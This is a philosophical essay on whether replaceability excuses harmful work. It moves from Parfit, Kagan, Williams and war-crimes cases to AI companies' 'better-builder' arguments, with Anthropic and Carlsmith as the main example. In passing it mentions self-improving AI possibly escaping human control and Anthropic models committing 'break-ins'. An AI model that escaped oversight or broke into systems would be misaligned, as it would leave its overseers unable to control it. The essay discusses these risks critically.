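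Appeals to fairness didn't persuade him either. Someone who stops pushing a stalled car makes the others push harder, but a voter who stays home when victory is certain adds nothing to other voters' burden. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes, raises the objection that failing to do one's share may be unfair even if it adds to nobody's burden. That seems right about an engineer who takes work that several colleagues gave up a bonus to refuse. The engineer's decision doesn't add to their loss, but they have some reason to resent it.

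Glover put more weight on side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, while the substitute might well have done nothing useful with the time. Taking the job makes such work look more respectable to colleagues. Refusing it on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. These effects depend on whether this particular scientist takes the job, so they remain even if a substitute would produce identical weapons.

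Side effects don't always favour refusing, though. Glover imagined a scientist nobody listens to, who has a large family, little money and almost no chance of another job. If the side effects don't give enough reason to refuse the job, he thought, we should accept the scientist's argument. He added, half in jest, that people who accept it should sometimes keep that to themselves.

Many people would still refuse. Glover named their view after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can at least take no part in lies, even if lies come to dominate the world. Glover's first objection was that people who hold this view avoid doing wrong themselves, but others may suffer as a result. He compared them with an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, whose only good deed was giving a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her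 out of a lake of fire. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, saying that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

The objection that refusing is selfish is weak in the engineer's case. If the colleague would do exactly the same work, refusing makes nobody worse off except perhaps the engineer, so consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can't call it selfish. The objection is more serious when the substitute would do more harm, as in Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist offered a weapons job that a keener rival would take if he refused.

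Glover also objected that the Solzhenitsyn principle assumes it is worse to do harm than to let the same harm happen. If soldiers are about to shoot a captive and invite a visitor to do it instead, the captive dies either way, and Glover doubted that it matters so much who fires. He thought we tend to confuse judging acts with judging people. We may admire a visitor who can't bring himself to shoot, because a horror of killing is a good trait, and still think that this horror sometimes leads people to choose wrongly.

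### Two killers and one death

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a case that is more awkward for consequentialists. Two people, X and Y, shoot the same man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if only one of them had fired. This is overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough. If an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes, neither X nor Y did anything wrong, which is absurd.

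Parfit answered that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. X and Y form such a group. The dancer Fred Astaire isn't a member, because X and Y could have prevented the harm without him.

Two companies that both build the same surveillance tool are like X and Y, who both fire. The engineer's colleague never wrote any code, so he is more like a man who would have fired if the first gunman had not. Parfit's principle applies only if there is a second harmful act, and being willing to act isn't one. So it explains what is wrong when two people both do the harm, but it doesn't clearly condemn one person who does it when someone else would have done it otherwise.

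The principle has another difficulty, even for X and Y. Suppose X is certain that Y will fire. X may agree that the two of them ought not to shoot, but X controls only one gun, and putting it down will save nobody. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, made this complaint about group duties in general: "I am not the group, but only a member of the group". It isn't clear how a group's duty becomes a duty of each member, or what a member should do when the group's duty conflicts with their own duties.

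Parfit came to agree that his solution was a mistake. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, concluded that X and Y together acted wrongly, in the sense that they could have produced a better outcome, but that neither did so individually. Blame is a separate question, which he thought depends on what each man believed and intended:

- If each thought he was the only gunman, both attempted murder, and each deserves as much blame as a lone killer.
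- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made it likelier that the other would, so each did wrong by agreeing.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot whatever he did, it depends on why he fired. He may have been obeying orders, or trying to spare the other the burden of having killed.

The case of prior agreement is uncomfortable for companies that excuse building a technology by saying their rivals would build it anyway. A company that announces it will build the technology whatever its rivals do isn't colluding with them, but it gives them some of the evidence they need to make the same excuse.

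Parfit also denied that blame is a fixed quantity to be shared out. His two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would. If he is right, ten companies that sell the same tool can't each accept only a tenth of the blame, and the engineer can't pass half of it to a colleague who was merely available to do the work.

### A small chance of making a difference

Kagan's own answer was that people seldom know their acts make no difference. His main example is a shop that orders another 25 chickens from a factory farm whenever it has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably not affect the order, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is therefore one chicken's suffering. Parfit had made the same point about nuclear engineers, who would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

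The calculation for the company whose rival had a 90% chance of replacing it also applies to an engineer refusing a job. Most engineers who refuse won't prevent any harm, but none of them can know in advance whether their own refusal will.

This is a good reply to someone who has merely assumed that a replacement will come, but Kagan conceded that it doesn't help if replacement is certain. He imagined a shopper who has proof that exactly 66 other chickens will be sold that day. Buying the 67th can't trigger an order, so a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from any influence on other shoppers. The engineer is likewise assumed to know that someone else would do the work.

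The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan that his method fails in many ordinary cases too. The method requires that whenever many acts together do harm, some of them make a real difference individually. One of Kagan's examples was a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current by an amount seemingly too small for the victim to notice. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and agony when they are all on. Kagan inferred that the report must change at some point, so at least one switch must change how the victim feels. Nefsky answered that the boundary of pain may be vague, so the victim's report could change at a switch that didn't make the pain worse.

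She also questioned the arithmetic, drawing on Mark Budolfson's work on slack in supply chains, as the philosopher Richard Chappell explains in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). If a shop routinely throws away unsold chickens, one customer's decision may be far less likely to change the shop's order than the average suggests. Budolfson made the general case in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Chappell is unpersuaded. He had argued in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that cases where acts seem to do harm together but make no difference individually are misdescribed, because either many of the acts each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot.

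For the engineer, Nefsky's point about vagueness matters less than Budolfson's point about slack, because a program either gets written or it doesn't. A large company with many applicants can absorb a resignation, just as a shop can absorb an unsold chicken. At such a company, dividing the harm by the number of engineers would overstate how much one of them could prevent by leaving, though it would understate the amount on a small team where only one person understands the code.

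Nefsky thinks that people can have a reason to act even if they won't make a difference. She says an act can *help* to bring about a good outcome as long as that outcome is still possible but might not happen because too few people act that way. *What is the point of helping?* (2020) argues that even if such reasons exist, they can't be the ones Nefsky identifies. Her account also gives little support to an engineer who is certain of being replaced, because refusing can help only if enough others might also refuse, and we have assumed they won't.

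### The consequentialist answer at full strength

If replacement is certain and equal, and there are no side effects, a consequentialist should say that the engineer did nothing wrong. This is more plausible than it sounds, because almost everyone accepts the same reasoning about doing good. In one of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but if you leave, a fifth person will take your place and you can save ten other people on your own. Clearly you should go, because staying to get credit for the rescue would let those ten people die.

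If replaceability can make a good deed pointless, it is odd to say that it never affects a bad one. Suppose the engineer gives half of the fee for the program to a hospital, and the colleague would have spent it on a car. If the engineer refuses, the journalists are just as exposed and the hospital has less money. Anyone who thinks the engineer should still refuse has to explain why a clean record matters more than the patients' treatment.

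In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell defends this conclusion for cases in which everyone else is certain to do the harm. He sees no point in trying to cooperate with people who won't, and thinks it "sensible" for a moral theory to permit going along. In his view, the fault lies with the others, who are determined to do wrong.

This reasoning works well for a single conscientious person among people who aren't, but badly when everyone uses the excuse. Suppose the colleague would also have said, truthfully, that the engineer would write the program anyway. Each then points to the other as the person who makes refusal useless, and a theory that excuses them both doesn't account for why the program exists.

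The philosopher Felix Pinkert, in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference*, proposes a fix that consequentialists can accept. People should do what is best given how others will actually behave, but they should also be disposed to do what would be best if others behaved differently. An engineer meets this second requirement if they would have refused had the colleague also refused, but not if they would have written the program even as the only person able to do it. In that case, the colleague's availability had nothing to do with the decision.

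This seems to me the most useful test of the excuse, although outsiders can't see what someone would have done. They can look for signs, such as whether the engineer checked whether anyone else was really willing, or tried to persuade the colleague to refuse too. In his book, Parfit made this kind of persuasion a duty. Someone who has done the best they could alone should still ask whether a group could have done better and, if possible, persuade its other members. The Google employees who signed the petition against Project Maven were doing this.

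Consequentialists can also blame someone whose act did no harm, because they judge blame by its effects. Excusing every replaceable person would remove a deterrent from all of them, and the experiments on replaceability suggest that this would do damage. A manager might therefore be right to discipline the engineer for the sake of the next project. The engineer could fairly complain of being made an example, since on this view the punishment isn't based on anything the engineer's act changed.

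### Responsibility without making a difference

Other philosophers think responsibility doesn't depend on making a difference. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will force him to do it if he decides against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black's presence played no part in it. The engineer has a weaker excuse than Jones, since nobody would have forced the engineer to write anything.

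But Frankfurt's example is about responsibility for an act, and the replacement excuse is usually about an outcome. Peter van Inwagen separated the two in *Ability and Responsibility* (1978). Suppose a gunman shoots a man who would otherwise have died from another cause. Van Inwagen held that the gunman can be responsible for that particular death, which he could have prevented, but not for the fact that the man is dead, which he could not have prevented. By this reasoning, the engineer is responsible for having written this program, but not for the fact that the police have one like it. Some philosophers hold people responsible even for unavoidable outcomes, if they freely brought them about.

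Frankfurt did allow that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they couldn't have done otherwise. If the replacement excuse works in a similar way, an engineer who took the job for the money and thought about substitutes only afterward can't use it. Even an engineer who thought about them beforehand needed another motive, because a colleague's availability may remove a reason to refuse the job but isn't a reason to accept it. We can still judge the engineer by that motive.

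Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, bases responsibility on taking part in what a group does. His book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which about a thousand bombers started a firestorm and killed up to 25,000 people. Any one crew could have stayed at its base without changing the result. Kutz argues that crew members are still accountable for what the force did, because each intended to do a part of it, even if they didn't want civilians to die.

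The engineer meets Kutz's condition by writing the program so that the company can deliver it to the police, while the colleague doesn't meet it because they took no part. Kutz's view fits cases where a substitute is waiting better than Parfit's group principle does. How far the view extends is less clear, since a cook at the airbase was also doing a job that kept the bombers flying. Kutz answers that accountability takes different forms, depending on the part a person played and who is holding them to account. Survivors could demand more of a pilot than of a cook, and more of either than a stranger could.

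On another common view, each of us has a duty not to harm people ourselves, which is different from a duty to reduce the total amount of harm. A thief who takes a man's wallet owes it back even if a second thief was about to take it, because the man's complaint is against the person who took it.

Galvin and Harris (2014) argue that the inability to make a difference is a problem for theories of rights as well as for consequentialism. They have climate change in mind, where one person's emissions have no detectable effect on anyone. The objection is fair there, because it is hard to say whose rights a single car journey violates. It has less force in the engineer's case, because the program leads the police to particular journalists and each step from the engineer's work to the harm is easy to follow. The engineer's contribution is no harder to trace if someone else would have built the program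 and the journalists would have suffered anyway.

### How courts treat harm that would have happened anyway

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* what the defendant did. If they applied this test literally, they would acquit both of Parfit's gunmen. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, thought the test "must break down altogether" in such cases unless courts also ask whether each act was enough to cause the result.

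In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire that the railway had started merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed a man's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the railway pay for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by pointing to the other. The court suggested that the result might be different if the second fire had been natural or much larger.

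That case had two actual fires, so it is closer to X and Y than to the engineer. *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), from New Hampshire, had one actual cause and one potential cause. A 14-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's exposed wire and died from the shock. Without the wire, he might have fallen to his death. The court held that the company could be liable, but that the damages should reflect the future the boy would otherwise have had. If the fall would have killed him, the company would owe nothing for his lost life and at most damages for his suffering from the shock.

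This is the closest the law comes to accepting the replacement excuse, and it affects what the defendant owes more than whether the defendant did wrong. In the boy's case, the alternative was also an accident. If the alternative is another wrongdoer who never acted, there is a good reason not to reduce damages in the same way. The victim can't sue someone for harm they would have done but didn't, so the reduction could leave the victim without compensation from anyone.

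Criminal law can also separate an act from its result. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the heroin. The US Supreme Court ruled that the dealer who sold him the heroin couldn't receive the 20-year minimum sentence for a sale that results in death. The dealer was still guilty of selling it. The man had actually taken the other drugs, though. The dealer couldn't have escaped the charge of selling heroin by proving that the man could have bought it from another dealer nearby.

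### Dražen Erdemović

The hardest legal case is that of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had good reason to think that his victims would die whatever he did. On 16 July 1995, Erdemović, a 23-year-old in the Bosnian Serb army, was in a group of soldiers ordered to shoot unarmed Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm near the village of Pilica. They killed about 1,200 people that day, and he estimated that he had shot about 70. He said that when he first refused, his commander told him to hand over his gun and line up with the prisoners.

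Erdemović later pleaded guilty at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal in The Hague. In October 1997 its appeal judges ruled by three votes to two that duress, meaning a threat that leaves a person no reasonable choice, can't be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, although it can reduce the sentence. Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, in the majority, thought the law should give soldiers a clear rule and protect the innocent without weighing one life against another. In their view, sympathy for Erdemović should affect only his sentence.

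Judge Antonio Cassese dissented. He agreed that duress could hardly ever excuse killing an innocent person, because a killer who saves his own life by taking another's does at least as much harm as he avoids. But he thought the comparison changes if others will very probably kill the victims whatever the accused does. Refusing then adds one more death and saves nobody. He cited decisions made after the Second World War, including one in which an Italian court acquitted a man who had taken part in executing partisans, on the grounds that they would have died even if he had sacrificed himself.

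Cassese would also limit the defence to people who faced an immediate threat to life or limb, had no other way to escape it, and had not knowingly got into the situation, for example by joining a unit that commits such crimes. In his argument, the certainty that others would kill the prisoners is not an excuse by itself and only affects whether giving in to the threat was disproportionate. The engineer, who risks at most a job, would have no defence under Cassese's rule or the majority's.

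According to Erdemović, his unit was ordered later that day to kill about 500 more men held in a public building in Pilica. He refused, and three comrades supported him, but other soldiers quickly took their place and carried out the killings. He survived this refusal, which makes it harder to know how much danger he had faced at the farm. In 1998, after a new guilty plea, the tribunal accepted that he had acted under duress and sentenced him to five years in prison, down from the original ten.

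### What the excuse leaves

The table applies the main views to the engineer, still assuming that the colleague would have written the same program on the same day and that refusing would have had no side effects.

| View | Was the act wrong? | Is the engineer to blame? | What does the engineer owe afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism about single acts | No, because it added no harm | Only if blaming would do some good | Whatever would now help most |
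| Consequentialism with Pinkert's requirement | Not for its effects, but a readiness to build regardless is a fault | Yes, unless the engineer would have refused if the colleague had | Whatever would now help most |
| Kutz on complicity | Yes, if what the police do with the program is wrong | Yes, depending on the part played | An answer to the journalists and a share in putting things right |
| A duty not to do harm oneself | Yes | Yes, unless there is another excuse, such as a threat | An apology and compensation |
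| The courts' approach | Yes, if the law forbids it | Yes, though a threat may reduce the sentence | Compensation, occasionally reduced for harm that was coming anyway |

On all these views, replaceability can at most reduce the harm that the engineer's act added, here to zero. For a consequentialist who looks only at single acts, that settles whether the act was wrong. The other views also consider the engineer's reasons, or what the engineer did to the journalists, neither of which a substitute would change. The views therefore disagree about how much of morality depends on added harm, and more evidence about replacements won't resolve that.

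The views differ less about what the engineer should do afterwards. If writing the program wronged the journalists, they have a better claim to the engineer's pay for it than the engineer does, while a consequentialist would care only about where the money does most good. But the engineer also knows how the program works, who ordered it and perhaps how to protect a phone against it. The colleague, who never wrote the program, knows none of this. Even a consequentialist who thinks that writing it did no harm can therefore say that the engineer now has a strong duty to speak, because nobody else can easily do so.

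Others could have fired Erdemović's rifle at the farm, and others did the shooting at Pilica after he refused, but very few of the men who had been there were willing to testify. Erdemović told journalists about the killings before his arrest, and prosecutors credited him with describing massacres they had not known about. He later gave evidence against senior officers.

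## Is it right to build something because others would build it worse?

The engineer's colleague would have written the same program. But if the colleague would have written a more harmful one, refusing could leave the journalists in greater danger, and the engineer might have a reason to do the work. Williams (1973) gave the best-known example of this problem, the case of a chemist called George, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*.

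George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory's work will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older chemist made the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

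A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, would readily conclude that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians could not avoid this conclusion by adding George's guilt to the calculation, because someone who had already decided that taking the job was best would have to regard the guilt as irrational. He thought they could not argue that George would set a bad example either, since his role was too private for many people to copy him.

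Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George, and he objected to how utilitarians reach it. They hold George as responsible for what he could have prevented, including his rival's work, as for what he does himself. But opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which George has built his life. Williams thought it absurd to demand that he drop it because his rival's plans mean that taking the job would have better consequences. In his view, the demand would separate George from his convictions, and he called it an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

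Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion case, a captain is about to have 20 captives shot, but offers to free 19 if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it, but did not think the answer was obvious. He didn't fully explain the difference between the two cases, but suggested it may matter that Jim's captives are standing in front of him, while George's victims are hypothetical.

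The integrity objection works better as a defence of someone who refuses than as a criticism of someone who accepts, because an engineer who has always wanted to build powerful AI betrays no deep commitment by building it. But Williams's remark about bad examples doesn't apply to the founders of a famous AI company, since investors, students and rivals watch what they do.

### From one job to a whole industry

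MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, accepted Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument, but thought that many people choosing a career were in a different position. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could earn a high salary as a petrochemical engineer and give much of it to charity. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. If she takes it, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off. Because she cares about the climate, she might even find ways to reduce the company's emissions a little. MacAskill argued that if the world's poorest people understood this, every one of them would ask her to take the job.

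MacAskill had two replies to the worry about integrity. The first was that many graduates have no deep commitment against working for an oil company. The second was that others oppose such work only because they care about the climate, so if taking the job would help the climate, they are mistaken to oppose it. He gave the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill did not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards, partly because the moral reasons against those jobs are much stronger.

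His hardest example to dismiss is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. An AI company that wants influence over the industry can't do the same, because it needs models about as good as its rivals'. Schindler's example therefore supports taking over a harmful project to do it badly much more than it supports taking one over to do it well.

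Sophie also fills an existing post, so the number of petrochemical engineers stays the same, whereas someone who founds a company adds a competitor. Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that even filling a post can have complicated effects, because each replacement leaves another job for someone else to fill. If George takes the weapons job, his zealous rival still needs work and may find it at another weapons laboratory.

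80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, later decided that it had overstated the importance of replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and notes that someone who suits a job very well is probably hard to replace. For a safety-minded AI researcher, being hard to replace can count both for and against joining a laboratory, because someone talented enough to make it noticeably safer may also noticeably speed up its work.

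### Better us than Russia or China

Governments use the better-builder argument to defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes. They say the regime will buy weapons from somewhere, so it is better for it to buy them from a democracy. As the political philosopher James Christensen presents the case in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, a democratic seller may gain some influence over the buyer, and it takes revenue away from Russia and China, which would spend the money on weapons of their own.

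Christensen then gives three replies that a consequentialist could accept. Another seller means more competition and lower prices, so the regime can afford more weapons. The democracy's weapons may also be better, which would make the regime more effective at oppressing people. And a country that sells to the regime loses any chance of persuading other countries to stop. He admits that lower prices would also reduce what Russia and China earn, which weakens the first reply.

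All three replies apply to AI. A new company can make AI cheaper and better for careless customers as well as careful ones, and its rivals may ignore its requests to hold back. The third reply is less certain for AI than for arms, though, because a company at the frontier can speak about the dangers with an authority that outsiders lack.

Sellers often know too little to argue that someone else would supply the buyer anyway. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that they "could buy CS gas from the US". According to Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, an official relying on this argument would first need to find out which products other suppliers are offering, how much of each, when and at what price, and whether their governments might withdraw permission. Britain later licensed a company to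 sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas. The government keeps no record of the value sold under such licences, so it could hardly know that the sales made no difference. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, also doubts that buyers who lose American weapons quickly find another source (*If we don't sell it, someone else will*, 2023).

Christensen thinks officials should presume that a sale will make a difference until they have evidence that it won't, because buyers usually have some reason for choosing one supplier over another. He also distinguishes sellers who would stop if they learned that a sale would do extra harm from those who would sell regardless. Victims can't tell which kind they are dealing with, and Christensen argues in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that this leads to a harm that remains even if another seller would step in. If Britain and France both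 offer a regime a gun, buying from one replaces buying from the other, but the regime's victims can resent both offers as insults.

### The risk of entering a race

A simple calculation shows what the better-builder argument needs. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose careless companies are developing a powerful technology, and there is a 10% risk that it causes a catastrophe. If a careful company led the field, the risk would be 5%. The careful company isn't sure to lead if it enters, but it has a 30% chance. Its entry would change the risk to

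0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%

This is 1.5 percentage points lower than if it had stayed out. But a new company also hires researchers, attracts investors and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The technology arrives sooner, and everyone has less time to learn how to control it. If the faster race adds 2 points, the risk rises to 10.5%, and the careful company has made the world more dangerous by entering.

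More generally, entering reduces the risk only if

chance of leading × (careless risk − careful risk) > risk added by acceleration

People who use the better-builder argument usually describe how careful they are and how careless their rivals would be, which is the left-hand side. They seldom estimate the right-hand side, which can reverse the answer.

Other changes to the assumptions matter too. The last two rows of the table keep the 2 points for acceleration.

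| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 10% |
| It enters and the race doesn't speed up | 8.5% |
| It enters and the race speeds up | 10.5% |
| Its rivals also copy some of its precautions, which lowers their risk to 9% | 9.8% |
| Its rivals copy nothing, and competition raises its own risk to 8% | 11.4% |

The fourth row represents the "race to the top" that Dario Amodei describes. A modest improvement in the rivals' behaviour is enough to make entry worthwhile again, because the rivals are still more likely to lead. The fifth row represents the danger suggested by the race model described earlier, in which teams cut their precautions to keep up.

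The comparison with staying out also assumes that the careful company's founders and staff would otherwise do nothing useful. If they would instead have spent those years on safety research or regulation and lowered the risk to 8%, entering would be the worse choice even if it didn't accelerate development.

### Should a worried researcher join Anthropic?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a choice like George's in November 2025 when he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He believed there was at least a 10% chance that the technology such companies were building would destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in it. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He saw only one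 viable justification for trying, which was that someone else might do it anyway.

Carlsmith went to Anthropic because he thought a frontier company could do some valuable things better than outsiders can. It can study safety on the most capable models and share the results, show the public when models behave dangerously, and support regulation that it would have to obey itself. He judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do such things, and that their value probably outweighed its contribution to the race. The industry looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he added that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was less sure of his conclusion than he wanted to be.

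Carlsmith didn't think his decision depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. A safety researcher might make a harmful company less harmful, and he knew people at worse institutions whose work he thought was right. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic should shut down at once to set an example, because some of its rivals seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. But he thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

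Some critics within AI safety think the harm from acceleration is much larger than Carlsmith allows. They argue that Anthropic, founded as a "safety-first" company, then competed to build the most capable models and shortened the time left to prepare so much that nothing it did later could make up for it. They see no safety breakthrough at Anthropic that could justify this acceleration, and they doubt that anyone can control such models well enough to stay safe. Carlsmith himself worried that so many safety researchers had gone to Anthropic that they might come to think alike, or hesitate to criticise it.

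Jacob Coxon made the same sort of judgment when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he thought both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

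Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was one of the people Carlsmith had thought right to work at Anthropic. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed even though they agreed about the danger, so their disagreement must lie in what each thought he could do about it. Anthropic can probably replace Coxon's research, but hiring a replacement won't undo the attention his resignation attracted. He got that attention partly because he had worked there, which is an argument for joining as well as for leaving.

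Critics made a broader attack on the company on 18 November 2026, the day before it first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". The statement also said that the company had quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served its own interests, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

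The signatories had very different reasons to object. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt superintelligence development. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leader of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) counted him among the notable names. They can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading and still disagree about what would happen if the company closed.

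The statement also doesn't compare Anthropic with its likely replacements, and a company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. But the charge about weakened pledges is relevant to the better-builder argument, since a company that enters because it is careful has to stay careful while it competes. If its precautions shrink whenever they become expensive, the 5% in the calculation was never realistic.

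### What a better builder should be able to show

The dispute about Anthropic is hard to settle partly because neither side has good figures. But builders who rely on the argument can provide most of the evidence it requires, and outsiders should expect them to.

Anyone who makes this argument should first name the substitute and explain what it would do worse. The older chemist who spoke to George knew exactly who would get the job. Anthropic's rivals are certainly real and, according to the lag figures, only months behind, but it is less clear how much worse they are. Huamani notes that Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. That doesn't prove that the two companies are equally careful, but a company's reputation isn't enough to show that it is more careful. Someone outside both companies should compare their specific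 practices, such as how closely each monitors its models.

Amodei has admitted that a leading company speeds up the field, so the company should also estimate, even if only roughly, how much it has done so. The estimate should count the researchers and money the company has drawn into the field, the ideas rivals have taken from it, and the products they released sooner because of it. A company that can't give a range should at least say how large the effect would have to be for it to regret entering the field.

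The third requirement is a condition for stopping, stated in advance. Anthropic used to have something close to one. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described its responsible scaling policy as a promise to stop building if its tools outstripped its ability to control them. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now says it would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, which leaves the company itself to judge whether that condition has been met.

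A company can reasonably be somewhat vague about when it would stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own opinion, has said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on. No company can know that years ahead, but it can say which signs of danger would count as reasons to stop and let outside evaluators look for them.

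The better-builder argument also stops justifying the builder's work once rivals become as careful as the builder, though people who use the argument rarely mention this. At that point, the builder no longer displaces anything worse. In the calculation, once every company carries a 5% risk, the careful company no longer reduces the danger but still adds 2 points by speeding up the race. A completely successful race to the top would therefore remove Anthropic's original reason for racing, unless its rivals would become careless again as soon as it left.

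A builder who says that rivals force it to continue should also support rules that bind them all. Anthropic has done this to some extent. Amodei wrote that the company backed SB 53, a California bill, while it waited for a national standard. The bill requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and exempts companies with revenue under $500 million a year. But it doesn't limit what Anthropic may build, so supporting it is a much weaker commitment than accepting such a limit.

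In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signatories, but none of the three companies' leaders. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, did sign. He is only one executive, but his signature makes it a little harder to assume that every Chinese developer would refuse a ban. A company might have good reasons to reject this wording. Carlsmith had not signed either, because he wanted to think through what kind of public support such a ban should require. Leaders who decline one proposal should say which binding limit they would accept.

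The last check is on self-interest. Ambitious people who accept the better-builder argument can see the work they want to do as their duty, and in AI that work can also make them extremely rich. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in the company for now, knowing that they could bias his judgment. He valued the donations he might make and the security and freedom the money would give him and his family, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

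A small bias can reverse the result. Suppose the careful company believes its own risk is 5% when it is really 7%, and its entry speeds up the race enough to add 1 percentage point. It expects to lower the risk from 10% to 9.5%, but actually raises it to 10.1%. MacAskill suggested that people who take lucrative jobs for good reasons should announce their plans publicly, or bind themselves legally to give the money away, in case their colleagues gradually change their values. That helps counter the influence of money, but not of loyalty to friends or the pleasure of being important. It would help more if people with nothing to gain from the company estimated the risks.

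### What the builder still owes

Even if a company meets all these requirements and is right to build, it is still imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. The fact that others would build worse systems doesn't remove the company's obligations to those people.

A company that builds AI because others would build it worse should tell the public what it knows. Its justification depends on estimates of danger, so the public needs to see those estimates, the incidents that changed them and any decision to weaken a safeguard. Staff should be free to criticise the company after they leave. The company can withhold information that would help rivals go faster or help criminals. Embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold information, because the company is asking people to trust it as more careful than its rivals.

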